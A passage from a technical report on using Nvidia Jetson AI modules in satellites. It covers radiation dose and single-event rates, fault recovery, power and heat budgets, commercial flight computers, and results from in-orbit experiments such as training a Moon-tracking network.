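| S-A2300 (AGX Orin Industrial) | Aitech | Tested to 10 krad | – | – |

The proton column is only a rough guide. Xavier appears to crash 18 times as easily as the older TX2, but the laboratories may have counted crashes differently. NASA aimed its beam at the main chip, partly avoiding the power circuits and flash memory.

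### The dose margin

Sewtz and Lampariello calculated that a year in a circular orbit at 500 km, inclined at 40° to the equator, would deliver a dose of 184 rad behind 10 mm of aluminum. That is about 1% of the AGX Orin's 19 krad limit, which the module would take 103 years to reach at that rate. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* gives a similar estimate from Google of 150 rad a year behind the same thickness of aluminum, for a different low orbit that passes near the poles.

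Engineers add a safety factor for errors in the radiation model and for differences between individual parts. The AcubeSAT team used a factor of at least 1.2, citing European policy. With this factor, the dose over five years in the DLR orbit is 1.1 krad, still only 6% of the limit.

Slater and colleagues nevertheless connected their result to "short-duration LEO missions". They were writing about the US Space Force, whose satellites face harsher radiation and stricter reliability and lifetime requirements than many commercial ones. Such missions can lose most of the DLR margin in several ways.

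Many small satellites have walls much thinner than 10 mm, which saves weight but lets in many more electrons. An aluminum box with a 10 by 9 by 4 cm interior, enough room for an AGX Orin, weighs about 1.2 kg with 10 mm walls and 0.2 kg with 2 mm walls. In the DLR simulation, 10 mm of aluminum reduced the electron flux about 60,000-fold.

Radiation exposure also depends on the orbit. Satellites in higher orbits spend more time among the trapped protons, and those that pass near the poles are less protected from solar storms. The DLR simulation used models of trapped particles for a quiet part of the solar cycle, so its figure does not include the radiation a large solar storm would add.

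Finally, a military customer may demand a larger safety factor, especially when the limit comes from a few samples of a commercial product. The manufacturer can change the supplier of a regulator or memory chip, and the new part may tolerate less radiation. The table shows how much the lifetime falls if the dose is higher and the customer requires a safety factor of two.

| Dose per year | AGX Orin (19 krad), no safety factor | AGX Orin, factor of two | Orin NX (36 krad), factor of two |
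|---|---|---|---|
| 184 rad (DLR case) | 103 years | 52 years | 98 years |
| 1 krad | 19 years | 9.5 years | 18 years |
| 5 krad | 3.8 years | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 krad | 1.9 years | 1 year | 1.8 years |

"Short-duration" is therefore a sensible description at several krad a year, but too pessimistic for a well-shielded satellite at 500 km. Total dose is unlikely to cause a Jetson Orin to fail during an imaging satellite's planned five-year life, provided the builder has calculated the dose for the satellite's actual orbit and shielding.

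### Why single events are the larger risk

Shielding is much less effective against single events. In the DLR simulation, 10 mm of aluminum stopped nearly all the electrons, but about a quarter of the protons above 1 MeV remained. Collisions in the metal also produced neutrons, which can also cause single events. Sewtz and Lampariello concluded that shielding alone was not enough, and they plan to switch the Jetson off during the worst passes through the South Atlantic Anomaly.

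The remaining protons allow a rough estimate of how often a module would crash. A flux of 29 protons per square centimeter per second adds up to about 0.92 billion in a year. Dividing this by the number of protons for one crash gives:

| Computer | Estimated crashes per year at 500 km |
|---|---|
| Xavier | 9 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.5 |
| Orin | 0.06, or one in about 15 years |

The estimate treats every proton as if it had an energy of 200 MeV, which overstates the effect of slower ones. But it leaves out heavy ions, neutrons and solar storms, and it depends on what the testers counted as a crash. Even at one crash in 15 years, a satellite still needs the restart circuit, because the first crash could come in the first week. An operator with 100 satellites would expect about six crashes a year.

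Other components may crash more often than the processor. The Orin NX and the Thor modules need an external drive, and *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes The Aerospace Corporation's August 2022 test of four candidates. Each drive was connected to its own Jetson Nano, which repeatedly wrote and read back test patterns during about eight hours in a 202 MeV proton beam. The two Western Digital drives had a tenth as many crashes as the drives from Swissbit and Greenliant, and one Greenliant drive failed permanently. The team expected a Western Digital SN530 to crash about once every two years at an altitude of around 500 km, roughly eight times the rate estimated for Orin itself. Each drive crash requires power cycling the Jetson.

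Silent errors, meaning wrong results without any warning from the hardware, can be much more common than crashes. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a test of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a data center AI chip, in a 67 MeV proton beam. The chip ran memory tests, arithmetic and a complete AI model. The system crashed once per 5,000 rad on average, while silent errors came every 14 to 20 rad. Memory errors that the error-correcting code could detect but not repair came every 44 rad.

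At 150 rad a year, one TPU would have about eight to ten silent errors a year, three or four uncorrectable memory errors a year, and a crash every 33 years. These rates are approximate because the mix of particles in orbit differs from the mix in the test beam. They also don't apply to Orin, because no Jetson contains this TPU. Still, silent and memory errors far outnumber crashes in the TPU, which suggests that counting only crashes, as was done for many of the Jetson results, can miss most of the errors.

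A few silent errors hardly matter for image filtering. The example satellite's camera produces more than a million tiles a day, and its ship detector will misjudge far more of them through its own mistakes than because of radiation. An error that persists does matter, however. In NASA's test of the SAKURA-II accelerator, described in *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025) repeatedly ran an object detector and an image classifier on the same pictures while an ion beam hit the accelerator. Without radiation, the confidence scores would have stayed exactly the same.

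Most bit flips changed a score slightly, and the next run was normal because the chip had reloaded its data from memory outside the beam. But sometimes the detector kept reporting the wrong objects, or none, until the team restarted the system. On a satellite, such a fault could lead the filter to delete good images for hours. Occasionally running a test image with a known answer would reveal the fault.

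SAKURA-II had no latch-up at LETs of up to 40.9, higher than ESA and Barcelona used for Orin. At an LET of 15, Roffe and colleagues' fitted curve gives a crash cross-section of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ cm², less than half of Orin's 10⁻⁴. The comparison is biased toward SAKURA-II because the host computer it needs was outside the beam, while the Orin result includes the CPU and operating system.

Roffe and colleagues also predicted 0.8 to 0.9 crashes over seven years at 800 km, 0.75 over five years in geostationary orbit, and 0.25 in one year on the way to the Moon. Almost all the crashes at 800 km would come from protons. In geostationary orbit, 98% would come from particles that ionize the silicon directly, mainly heavy ions. A proton test is therefore a reasonable basis for planning a mission in low Earth orbit but a poor one for geostationary orbit.

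### The missing test of Thor

Searches of the web, news and research papers in December 2026 found no public radiation test of any Thor module. Private tests may well exist, since companies that build flight computers have good reasons not to publish their results, and some clearly do run radiation tests. The program for *Session 3* (2025) of the G-RADNEXT Workshop, a meeting on radiation testing, lists a talk by Lembit Sihver of Cosmic Shielding on Jetson Orin behind shielding in proton and ion beams, and one by Wouter Benoot of EDGX on his company's testing experience.

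Aitech plans to build IGX Thor into the S-A2300 design, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aitech to integrate NVIDIA IGX Thor platform into S-A2300 space AI supercomputer*. This is the closest public link between Thor and a radiation-tested product. However, the S-A2300 that Aitech irradiated in 2025 contained an Orin module, so the test result does not apply to a version with Thor.

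Engineers also cannot predict Thor's behavior from earlier Jetsons. Thor has a different GPU generation, a newer manufacturing process and twice as much memory as the AGX Orin. The published results do not follow a steady trend, since Xavier looks worse than the TX2 before it, and Orin much better than both. Even two Orin modules differ by a factor of about two in their dose limits. A good result for Jetson Thor would be encouraging for IGX Thor, which uses the same chip, but it would not cover components that differ elsewhere on the module.

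The word "approved" might also come from Thor's safety features, which follow standards for cars and industrial machines. Rodriguez-Ferrandez and colleagues note that automotive chips get only the minimal radiation testing that the car standard requires, sometimes with no test for latch-up. A car chip only has to withstand the weak radiation at ground level, so passing such a test would not show that it is ready for orbit.

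Nvidia has made a better-supported claim of this kind before. In 2023 it called the Jetson AGX Xavier Industrial, in a rugged enclosure, "a good candidate" for satellites in low and geosynchronous orbits, and cited *Sources of Single Event Effects in the NVIDIA Xavier SoC Family* (Rodriguez-Ferrandez, Tali and colleagues, 2022). The paper is a proton study, so it supports the claim much better for low orbits than for geosynchronous ones.

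To rely on Huang's statement, a satellite builder would need the same sort of evidence for the exact Thor module on order: the dose at which powered samples failed, the crash and silent error rates in a proton beam, and the highest LET at which a hot chip did not latch up. Until Nvidia or a customer publishes these figures, the builder has to request them privately or pay for beam time.

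## Building a commercial module into a satellite

Even with good radiation data, a satellite builder has to assume the module will sometimes fail. The flight computer built around it must recover from those failures, handle bursts of power use and transfer the module's heat to the rest of the satellite.

### Supervision and recovery

DLR's design combines a radiation-hardened GR740 processor and programmable read-only memory (PROM) with a commercial Jetson on a custom radiation-hardened carrier board. The PROM holds a protected copy of the software. All communication with the rest of the spacecraft goes through the GR740, so a faulty Jetson cannot send bad commands directly to other systems.

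The Jetson sends the GR740 a heartbeat, a short signal at regular intervals. If the heartbeat stops, a timer called a watchdog runs out and the GR740 intervenes. Sewtz and Lampariello's design first restarts the AI task, then its container, and restarts the whole Jetson only if neither helps. It rewrites the Jetson's drive from the PROM only if radiation may have corrupted the data. The software can also save checkpoints, so a task can continue from its last saved state instead of starting again.

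A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is still running. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out that a watchdog detects a stalled computer but may miss wrong results. Running a known test image catches some of these errors. At 25.6 milliseconds per tile, one test a minute takes up 0.04% of the computer's time.

If the PROM can be written only before launch, as its name suggests, rewriting the drive from it would erase any model that operators had uploaded since, and sending that model again over a slow link could take months. SpIRIT, the Australian nanosatellite, has a more flexible system for its Jetson Nano. Every 60 seconds, a program computes a short fingerprint of each important file and its backup and compares both with stored values. It replaces a damaged copy with a good one, and if every copy is bad, it logs the error so that operators can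 upload the file again (Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues). But the program runs on the Jetson, so it stops when the Jetson crashes.

DLR's planned shutdowns over the South Atlantic Anomaly, where trapped protons come closest to the ground, somewhat reduce computing time. If a satellite crosses the region for 15 minutes on seven of its 15 daily orbits, its Jetson is off for 105 minutes a day, or 7% of the time. The camera can still take pictures there and store them for later. SpIRIT keeps its Jetson off over both the anomaly and the polar regions, so it loses more computing time.

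An Orin module crashes roughly once in 15 years, so it hardly needs this measure to avoid crashes. The main benefits are probably fewer silent errors and fewer crashes of the external drive.

### Where Linux fails

A restart works only if the fault has not also disabled whatever performs it. *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation* reports on three small Linux computers exposed to protons of 20 to 58 MeV: a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, an NXP i.MX 8M Plus, and an FPGA configured as a processor. None was a Jetson, and none used ECC. The researchers then searched the logs for where each failure began in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

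On the Raspberry Pi and the FPGA, memory management and device drivers accounted for 67% to 78% of the failures. On the NXP board, about 90% involved the built-in flash storage. Three of those failures followed the same course:

1. The storage stopped responding, and a hardware reset did not revive it.
2. Linux made the file system read-only to prevent further damage.
3. Programs that needed code from the storage began to crash. One of them was the process that starts and stops all the others.
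4. That process tried to reboot the computer, but the reboot instructions were on the failed storage.

Only a full power cycle could end the deadlock. The paper is inconsistent about whether the storage chip was in the beam, so the fault may have started in either the chip or the part of the processor that controls it.

The case matters for Jetson designs because the AGX Orin has the same type of built-in storage, while the Orin NX and Thor depend on an external drive. The watchdog must be outside the Jetson and able to cut power to both the module and the drive, since a reset signal may not be enough. Restarting a container won't help if the kernel is corrupt, because all containers share it.

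### Fault-tolerant software and its cost

Hardware ECC reduces memory bandwidth by about 12%, according to *Where Linux Breaks Under Radiation*. On a module without ECC, software can store its own correction bits. To correct one flipped bit in every byte, it needs five extra bits per byte, or 62.5% more memory.

Another method is to run a computation three times and take the majority result. The DLR framework includes a voting program for this, but the first flights will carry only one Jetson. Three runs on one Jetson take three times as long, and voting on them won't catch a flipped bit in the model's weights because each run reads the same weights. Three Jetsons would catch that error but need three times the power, and a solar storm could crash several of them at nearly the same time.

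Voting is hard to justify for an image filter, which makes many more mistakes of its own than radiation causes. Voting makes more sense for DLR's second mission, planned for 2028, because the Jetson will help a robot arm grasp another satellite, and an error could damage either spacecraft.

Developers can also make a network less sensitive to flipped bits. If the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The usual activation function between layers passes on any positive number unchanged, so one such value can overwhelm the calculations in later layers. Converting a model to 8 bits reduces this risk, but the model usually still contains some 32-bit numbers, such as scale factors.

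Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, propose a design called RedNet that changes this rule:

output = log(x + 1) if x is between 0 and θ; otherwise 0

The limit θ is the largest value that the layer produces on sample images in normal operation. With θ at 20, an input of 10 becomes 2.4, and a corrupted input of 10³⁸ becomes zero. RedNet also has extra exits partway through the network. If an early exit gives a confident answer, the computer skips the remaining layers and any errors in them.

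Wang and colleagues simulated flipped bits in five image analysis tasks. In the worst case, 100 flips cut the accuracy of an unprotected scene classifier from 92% to 2.2%. Flips in neighboring memory cells, which one particle can cause, did more harm than the same number of isolated flips. With 500 flips, two of the unprotected models lost at least 10% of their accuracy in more than a fifth of the trials, but with RedNet this never happened.

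Wang and colleagues also measured RedNet's speed on a Jetson Xavier NX payload identical to the one on Chaohu-1, a Chinese radar satellite. The early exits raised the classifier's throughput by 8.4% with no loss of accuracy. Looser settings raised throughput by 16.9%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 92.4%.

These tests probably overstate how much a satellite at 500 km needs RedNet. Wang and colleagues estimate that a program using 40 MB would have about 150 bit flips a day, but they base this on memory chips aboard Jason-2, which flew at 1,336 km, where there are many more trapped protons. Even at that rate, a computer that reloaded its model from a good copy every hour would accumulate only about six flips between reloads. RedNet is most attractive for the Orin NX, which has no listed ECC, and for models that run for long periods without being reloaded. Developers have to retrain the model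 to use RedNet. They should also repeat the bit-flip tests after compressing or adapting a model, because either step can change which bits matter most.

| Measure | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ECC in hardware | About 12% of memory bandwidth | Several flips in one word; errors in the processor's logic |
| ECC in software | 62.5% more memory, plus processor time | Several flips in one byte |
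| Scrubbing (regularly reading and repairing memory) | Processor time and memory bandwidth | Errors that do harm between two checks |
| Checking system files on every read | About 10% slower reads; files must be read-only | Faults in memory or the processor; it detects damage but does not repair it |
| Voting among three computers | Three times the hardware and power | Faults that affect all three |
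| External watchdog | An extra circuit; downtime during restarts | Wrong results; data lost before the restart |
| Switching off over the Anomaly | 7% of the time in the example | Particles elsewhere in the orbit |
| RedNet | Retraining; slightly more memory | Crashes of the operating system |

### Supplying the power

A satellite that can supply a module's average power may still fail to supply its peaks. *Learning in Orbit* reports this problem in a ground test of a Jetson TX2. The computer lost power about 30 seconds into training a neural network because very short spikes of current pulled the supply below the 12 volts the computer needed.

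The team solved the problem by switching the TX2 from its 20 W mode to its 15 W mode, which lowers the clock speeds. An earlier stress test had missed the problem because it multiplied matrices on the GPU in an endless loop, which used more power on average than the flight software but did not produce the same spikes. Builders should therefore test the power supply with the actual flight software.

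A module can also draw much less power than its rated maximum. *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2026) reports that when an Orin NX, which can draw up to 40 W, ran an 840-million-weight model, the complete board drew between 10.8 and 32 W. The paper still describes the Orin NX as a heavier load than many small satellites need or carry.

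### Storing and radiating the heat

In a vacuum, heat can leave the module only by conduction into the satellite and then by radiation into space. A block of metal can absorb it for a while. The block's running time is:

time = mass × specific heat × temperature rise ÷ power

Sewtz and Lampariello considered an aluminum block of 90 × 90 × 10 mm, which weighs 0.219 kg. Aluminum needs 900 joules to warm one kilogram by one degree. At 15 W, the worst case for the 8 GB Orin NX in its power-saving mode, the block warms from 20 to 80 °C in:

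0.219 × 900 × 60 ÷ 15 = 787 seconds, or about 13 minutes

At Thor's maximum of 130 W, the same block lasts 91 seconds. Thor would need 1.9 kg of aluminum to run for 13 minutes. A colder start also extends the running time. In simulations of SpIRIT, the idle Jetson was at −14 to −21 °C, and from −15 °C the DLR block would last nearly 21 minutes at 15 W.

Wax stores more heat for its weight because it absorbs a lot of energy as it melts. Sewtz and Lampariello replaced the inside of the block with a wax that melts at 77 to 80 °C, leaving aluminum walls 2 mm thick. This block lasts 22.6 minutes at 15 W, including 10.6 minutes at a steady 77 °C while the wax melts. It weighs only 0.14 kg, calculated from their constants. With Thor at full power, it would last 2.6 minutes.

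They calculate that the wax would have to be 10.6 mm thick for 30 minutes at 15 W, and 15.9 mm for 45 minutes. These figures appear to leave out the heat that the aluminum absorbs. Including it gives about 8.5 and 13.6 mm. The calculation also assumes that heat spreads evenly, but wax conducts heat poorly, so a real block would probably need metal fins inside.

The stored heat must leave before the next run. A radiator gives off, per square meter:

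heat = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, which measures how well the surface radiates on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 40 °C (313 K) and an emissivity of 0.85, a surface radiates about 460 W/m². Thor running continuously at 130 W therefore needs 0.28 m² of radiating surface. The largest side of a 6U CubeSat, a satellite of about 10 × 20 × 30 cm, is only 0.06 m².

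Sunlight reduces the amount of the computer's heat that a radiator can remove. A white radiator that faces the Sun and absorbs 20% of the light takes in about 270 W/m², leaving only 190 W/m² for the computer. Thor would then need nearly 0.7 m² of radiator. The Earth also warms any radiator that faces it, so designers prefer to point radiators at dark space. A hotter radiator gives off more heat, about 590 W/m² at 60 °C, but the chip has to be hotter still for heat to flow to the radiator.

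The enclosure can both carry heat away and shield against radiation. SpIRIT's Jetson is mounted on a single aluminum frame that provides 3 mm of shielding, and a soft filler carries heat to the frame from the CPU, the GPU and the power chip. When the team ran the computer for about ten hours in a vacuum chamber, it reached a comfortable 43 °C, but this older Jetson draws only about 5 W. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) suggests saving weight by adding extra metal only over sensitive parts such as voltage regulators.

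### How long each module can run

Suppose a small satellite has 0.12 m² of solar cells with an efficiency of 28%. They produce 46 W in direct sunlight, or 29 W averaged over a 95-minute orbit with 60 minutes of sunlight. This assumes that the cells always face the Sun and ignores losses. The radio, the pointing system and the main computer need most of this, so the AI computer gets an average of 10 W. Its running time is:

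minutes per orbit = 95 × 10 ÷ module power

The table uses each module's maximum power, plus the lowest setting listed for IGX Thor.

| Module and power | DLR's solid block lasts | Radiator for continuous use at 40 °C | Minutes per orbit on 10 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX 16GB, 25 W | 7.9 min | 0.05 m² | 38 |
| Orin NX 16GB, "super" mode, 40 W | 4.9 min | 0.09 m² | 24 |
| AGX Orin 64GB, 60 W | 3.3 min | 0.13 m² | 16 |
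| AGX Orin Industrial, 75 W | 2.6 min | 0.16 m² | 13 |
| IGX Thor, lowest setting, 40 W | 4.9 min | 0.09 m² | 24 |
| Jetson Thor or IGX Thor, 130 W | 1.5 min | 0.28 m² | 7 |

To use its full energy allowance, every module in the table needs more cooling than the solid block provides. They all need the same amount, because each turns 57,000 joules per orbit into heat. About 1.1 kg of aluminum could absorb all of that heat while warming from 20 to 80 °C. The radiator then needs to shed only the average of 10 W, which takes about 0.02 m² at 40 °C.

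Thor's running time of seven minutes is a best case. A supervisor that draws 2 W continuously leaves 8 W for the module, which cuts the running time to under six minutes, including startup. The battery must also supply most of the 130 W, since the solar cells produce at most 46 W.

Seven minutes can still be enough for useful work, because Thor completes more operations per joule than Orin when memory speed does not limit it. Because the runs are so short, an operator can also usually schedule them outside the South Atlantic Anomaly without losing computing time.

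A module can draw much less power than its limit allows. The building damage network would need 32 minutes on an AGX Orin to process all the images that the example satellite takes in an orbit. Running at the test's 30 W limit for that long would use the entire 10 W allowance, but the network drew only 12.5 W, which averages 4.2 W over the orbit.

### Flight computers on the market

Three companies on Nvidia's current list sell flight computers for satellites: Aitech, EDGX and Aethero. Sidus Space, not on that list, also makes one. The figures in the table below are the makers' claims, except for power ranges labeled as the module's own. A dash means no public figure was found.

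| Computer | Module | Power | Mass | Stated lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aitech S-A2300 | AGX Orin Industrial | – (module: 15–75 W) | – | – |
| EDGX Sterna | Orin NX | 10–45 W | Under 1 kg | Seven years |
| Aethero NxN | Orin NX | – (module: 10–40 W) | – | More than seven years |
| Aethero NxA | One or two AGX Orin or Thor modules | – (module: 15–60 W for Orin, up to 130 W for Thor) | – | More than seven years |
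| Sidus FeatherEdge Gen 3 | Jetson AGX | – | – | – |

EDGX's Sterna has the most complete public specifications. satsearch's *EDGX Sterna DPU* lists a volume of 0.5U, or about 10 × 10 × 5 cm, and a built-in supervisor that monitors the computer and restores it after faults. It also lists a 2.5 W mode, which is far below the Orin NX's 10 W minimum, so the Orin NX is probably asleep or off in that mode.

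EDGX says the computer adjusts its power between 10 and 45 W as conditions change. The company's technology chief, Wouter Benoot, said in Advanced Television's *EDGX demos AI computing system on SpaceX Transporter-16* (2026) that the aim is to process as much as the orbit's power and thermal budget allows, "which changes constantly". The satellite has to provide much of the cooling, because a box of this size has an outer surface of about 0.04 m², less than half the area it would need to radiate 40 W by itself at 40 °C.

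The seven-year lifetime comes from TelecomTV's *EDGX boasts AI edge computing trial in space*, and EDGX calls its figure a target. NVIDIA mentions five-year missions in sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit common among imaging satellites. Sterna first launched in March 2026, so neither figure is based on experience in orbit.

**Aethero NxN and NxA.** Aethero also combines a commercial module with a more robust supervisor. Antmicro (2026), an engineering company that helped develop both computers, says Aethero adds radiation-hardened and fault-tolerant parts for critical functions, along with shielding and protective software. In the NxN, small companion processors control the Jetson. They run Zephyr, a compact operating system for devices that must respond on time (Zephyr Project's *Space Flight Heritage Aethero NxN Edge Computing Module with Zephyr-controlled payload*).

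Aethero advertises its computers as "radiation hardened", but this cannot apply to the Jetson module inside. Aethero rates the computers at more than 50 krad, which is higher than the dose limit that ESA and Barcelona found for powered Orin devices. Both figures could be correct if Aethero's rating includes shielding.

An NxA with two Thor modules would draw up to 260 W. The example satellite could run it for less than four minutes per orbit, so the NxA needs a much larger spacecraft. Aethero's planned Titan mission uses a satellite platform with 3.4 kW of peak power, according to ISS Tracker's *Aethero developing Titan satellite to advance space-based data center ambitions*. Titan's advertised computing power of more than 16,000 TFLOPS is equivalent to about eight Thor modules at Nvidia's headline rating. Together, eight modules would draw up to 1,040 W.

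The **Aitech S-A2300** has the strongest memory protection of the Orin-based computers here because its AGX Orin Industrial module has ECC. It also has a 1 TB drive and a cold plate, a metal surface that conducts heat into the satellite (Oxford). Aitech expected it to be ready for flight by early 2026 and offered customers its radiation test reports on request, according to Defense Advancement's *Aitech's Compact AI Supercomputer to Enhance Space Edge Processing Computing*.

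Aitech's plans for IGX Thor warrant more caution. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that future versions could reach 5,581 FP4 TFLOPS. Nvidia gives that figure for the larger T7000 board with a separate graphics card, and together they can draw 430 W. On an average power budget of 10 W, such a computer could run at that power for about two minutes per orbit.

**Sidus FeatherEdge.** Sidus Space (2025) used a Google Coral module in the first generation, the Orin NX in the second and a Jetson AGX module in the third. The third generation is a plug-in board in the 3U VPX format, which is common in military electronics. Its listed uses include radar processing and autonomous satellite operations.

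## What has flown and what it showed

Satellites have carried Jetson modules since at least 2021, and several have run AI models on them in orbit. But only two of the missions in the table have published results from repeated runs in enough detail to judge how well the computer worked. A dash in the table means the sources discussed below do not give the information.

| Satellite | Operator | Module | Launch | Task | Published result |
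|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Z | Spiral Blue | Jetson Nano | July 2021 | Processing satellite images | – |
| Chaohu-1 | – | Xavier NX | 2022 | Running neural networks on images | Ground tests of an identical payload |
| SE-1 | Spiral Blue | Xavier NX | January 2023 | Running an AI model | – |
| Up to five satellites | Orbital Sidekick | AGX Xavier | By May 2024 | Monitoring pipelines | Leak counts for the whole service |
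| Pelican-2 | Planet | Jetson | January 2025 | Analyzing images | – |
| CubeSat with Edge Node Lite | The Aerospace Corporation | TX2 NX | By July 2025 | Training a network; tracking the Moon | 12 experiments, with files intact after a year |
| Pelican-4 | Planet | Jetson Orin | By March 2026 | Finding airplanes | 80% accuracy in a first test |
| "Sat-1" | – | Orin NX | – | Answering questions about images | 25 of 25 requests completed |
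| "Sat-2" | – | AGX Orin | – | Answering questions about images | 25 of 25 requests completed |
| Satellite with Sterna | EDGX (computer) | Orin NX | March 2026 | Demonstrating the computer | – |
| Relay satellites | Kepler | Jetson Orin | – | Managing and routing data | – |
| Hosted computers | Sophia Space | Jetson Orin | Planned | Running customers' software | – |
| Elytra | Firefly Aerospace | Jetson | 2027 at the earliest | Imaging the Moon | Not yet launched |

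Nvidia says its computing first reached orbit in 2018 but does not name the mission. *Learning in Orbit* lists spacecraft that have used AI, and the earliest one with an Nvidia processor is SE-Z, from the Australian company Spiral Blue. The list draws on public information, so it could have missed an earlier flight, and the 2018 mission remains unidentified.

### A network trained in orbit

The best documented Jetson in space is a TX2 NX, two generations older than Orin. It flies on a 6U CubeSat in a near-polar orbit at about 500 km. *Learning in Orbit* describes 12 experiments that researchers from the California Institute of Technology and The Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit, ran on it over about a year. The payload, Edge Node Lite, is a trial for a planned group of small satellites that will practice flying in formation and approaching one another.

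The team wanted to train a neural network on the satellite and then let the network steer it. For a target they chose the Moon, seen through a thermal camera, which records the infrared radiation that objects give off and therefore works day and night. The network's task was segmentation, which means deciding for every pixel whether it belongs to the Moon. The process had four steps:

1. Before launch, the team trained a small network called Fast-SCNN to imitate DINO, a larger vision model, on about 14 million images of all kinds of objects.
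2. The satellite photographed the Moon and sent the pictures down.
3. The team marked the Moon in 40 of the pictures and uploaded these labels.
4. The Jetson adjusted the network until its output matched the labels.

The labels took up 172 KB and the trained network 6.5 MB, so training on board made the upload about 38 times smaller. At 200 KB a day, the speed of SpIRIT's link, the labels would take a day to send and the network a month.

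Imitating DINO should help most when labels are scarce. In a ground test on a public satellite image dataset, it raised the segmentation score from 0.68 to 0.76. When only one eighth of the dataset was used for training, it raised the score from 0.54 to 0.64. It made almost no difference on a simpler set of images from the team's own laboratory.

The first training in orbit took place on August 8, 2025. The Jetson went through its training pictures 60 times in about 13 minutes, and the network scored above 0.9. The score is the area where the prediction and the label overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. For example, if the network and the label each mark 100 pixels as Moon and 90 of them match, together they cover 110 pixels, so the Moon's score is 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82. If the only other class is the background, which is easy to recognize and scores nearly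 1, the average is about 0.91.

So a score above 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the network traced the Moon's edge precisely. The team also reserved only eight of the 40 pictures for testing, and all of them showed the same object.

Heat was not a problem. The GPU warmed by only 1 to 4 °C during training, partly because it was thermally connected to the satellite's wall and the satellite was in Earth's shadow.

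The team believes this was the first time anyone trained a model on a GPU aboard a free-flying spacecraft. The Italian company D-Orbit had already trained a cloud detector in orbit on Intel's low-power Myriad X, aboard a spacecraft launched in 2022. Later in 2025, Starcloud trained a small language model on an H100, a far larger Nvidia GPU.

### Steering by the Moon

To follow the Moon, the satellite repeated a short cycle. The camera took a picture, the network marked the Moon, and the software calculated its center. A Kalman filter combined this measurement with a prediction based on the Moon's earlier movement across the image. The attitude control system then turned the satellite to bring the Moon to the middle of the picture.

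The team tried this seven times between November 25, 2025 and January 30, 2026. The code crashed in the first run, and the Kalman filter's estimate went astray in the second. In several later runs, the satellite kept swinging past the Moon. One cause was the control gain, the number by which the software multiplies the measured error to decide how far to turn. If the satellite finishes each turn before the next picture, then:

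next error = (1 − gain) × current error

The team had set the gain to 2 by mistake. When the Moon was 10 pixels left of center, the satellite turned by 20 pixels, which put the Moon 10 pixels to the right. The next correction put it 10 pixels to the left again, and the satellite kept swinging back and forth. A gain of 0.5 halves the error at every step.

Delay made the swings worse. The camera software stored up to four pictures in a queue, so at one picture per second the network could be processing a picture taken a few seconds earlier, when the Moon was in a different position. The team shortened the queue to one picture and doubled the frame rate. The table shows the distance in pixels between the Moon's estimated position and the center of the image, which is 640 pixels wide.

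| Run | Pictures per second | Queue | Gain | Average error, first three minutes | Error after three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 10 | – | – | – | 168 | 197 |
| January 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 200 | 188 |
| January 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 580 | 2,357 |
| January 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 177 | 37 |
| January 26 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| January 30 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 1.2 |

The error on January 9 is larger than the image because the software did not yet limit the filter's estimate to positions inside the frame.

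Only the last two runs tracked the Moon well, but the team traced the earlier problems to control software and settings, not to the Jetson or radiation. On the ground, the same type of module needed 93 milliseconds per picture, so at two pictures a second the processor was idle more than 80% of the time.

The Moon is a fairly easy target because it stands out clearly from a dark sky. Some pictures were still overexposed or streaked, and the team thinks the streaks appeared when the Sun crossed the camera's view. The network's outline of the Moon varied from picture to picture, which caused the small swings that remained. A spacecraft in front of the warm, cloudy Earth would probably be much harder to follow.

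### A year of file checks

The satellite stores its files with OpenZFS, a file system that keeps a checksum for every block of data so it can detect when a block has changed. The team set it to keep two copies of critical operating system files so that it could repair one from the other. OpenZFS checked every file on the drive six months and 12 months after launch and found no corruption.

The drive ran for only about 45 hours during that year, or 0.5% of the time. The satellite's main computer usually limits the payload to less than an hour per session. The result is good evidence that a commercial drive can keep its data for a year at 500 km while mostly switched off, but we can infer very little from it about a Jetson that filters images all day.

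The team saw no sign of radiation faults during the 45 hours of experiments. By the rule used for beam tests, this is compatible with a rate of up to three faults in that time, or one every 15 hours, at 95% confidence. The true rate is almost certainly far lower. The team's proton test led it to expect about one drive crash every two years, or a chance of roughly 1 in 400 over 45 hours. A run without faults was therefore likely even if crashes were several times more frequent than estimated.

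The experiments also did not check the GPU's arithmetic, so errors could have passed unnoticed. The team lists the long periods without power, the drive's radiation tolerance and the mild environment as likely reasons the files stayed intact.

### Orin through 91 shutdowns

*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed results for Orin, from two satellites labeled Sat-1 and Sat-2. Sat-1 has an Orin NX with 16 GB of memory, and Sat-2 has an AGX Orin with 64 GB. The researchers ran a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. An operator can give such a model a new task by changing the question, without training and uploading another network.

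The drawback is that these satellites can do little computing. A typical three-minute session processes eight images, or one every 22 seconds, and the satellite may cut the power well before the three minutes are up. On Sat-1, running the model heated the payload's enclosure from 45 to 55 °C in 48 seconds, and the satellite then switched the payload off. In records based on the satellites' telemetry, uninterrupted periods averaged about 40 seconds on Sat-1 and just under two minutes on Sat-2.

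Such short periods are plausible for a small payload that is already warm. The aluminum block in DLR's calculation lasts 13 minutes at 15 W because it can warm by 60 °C. If it could warm by only 10 °C and the module drew 25 W, it would last 79 seconds.

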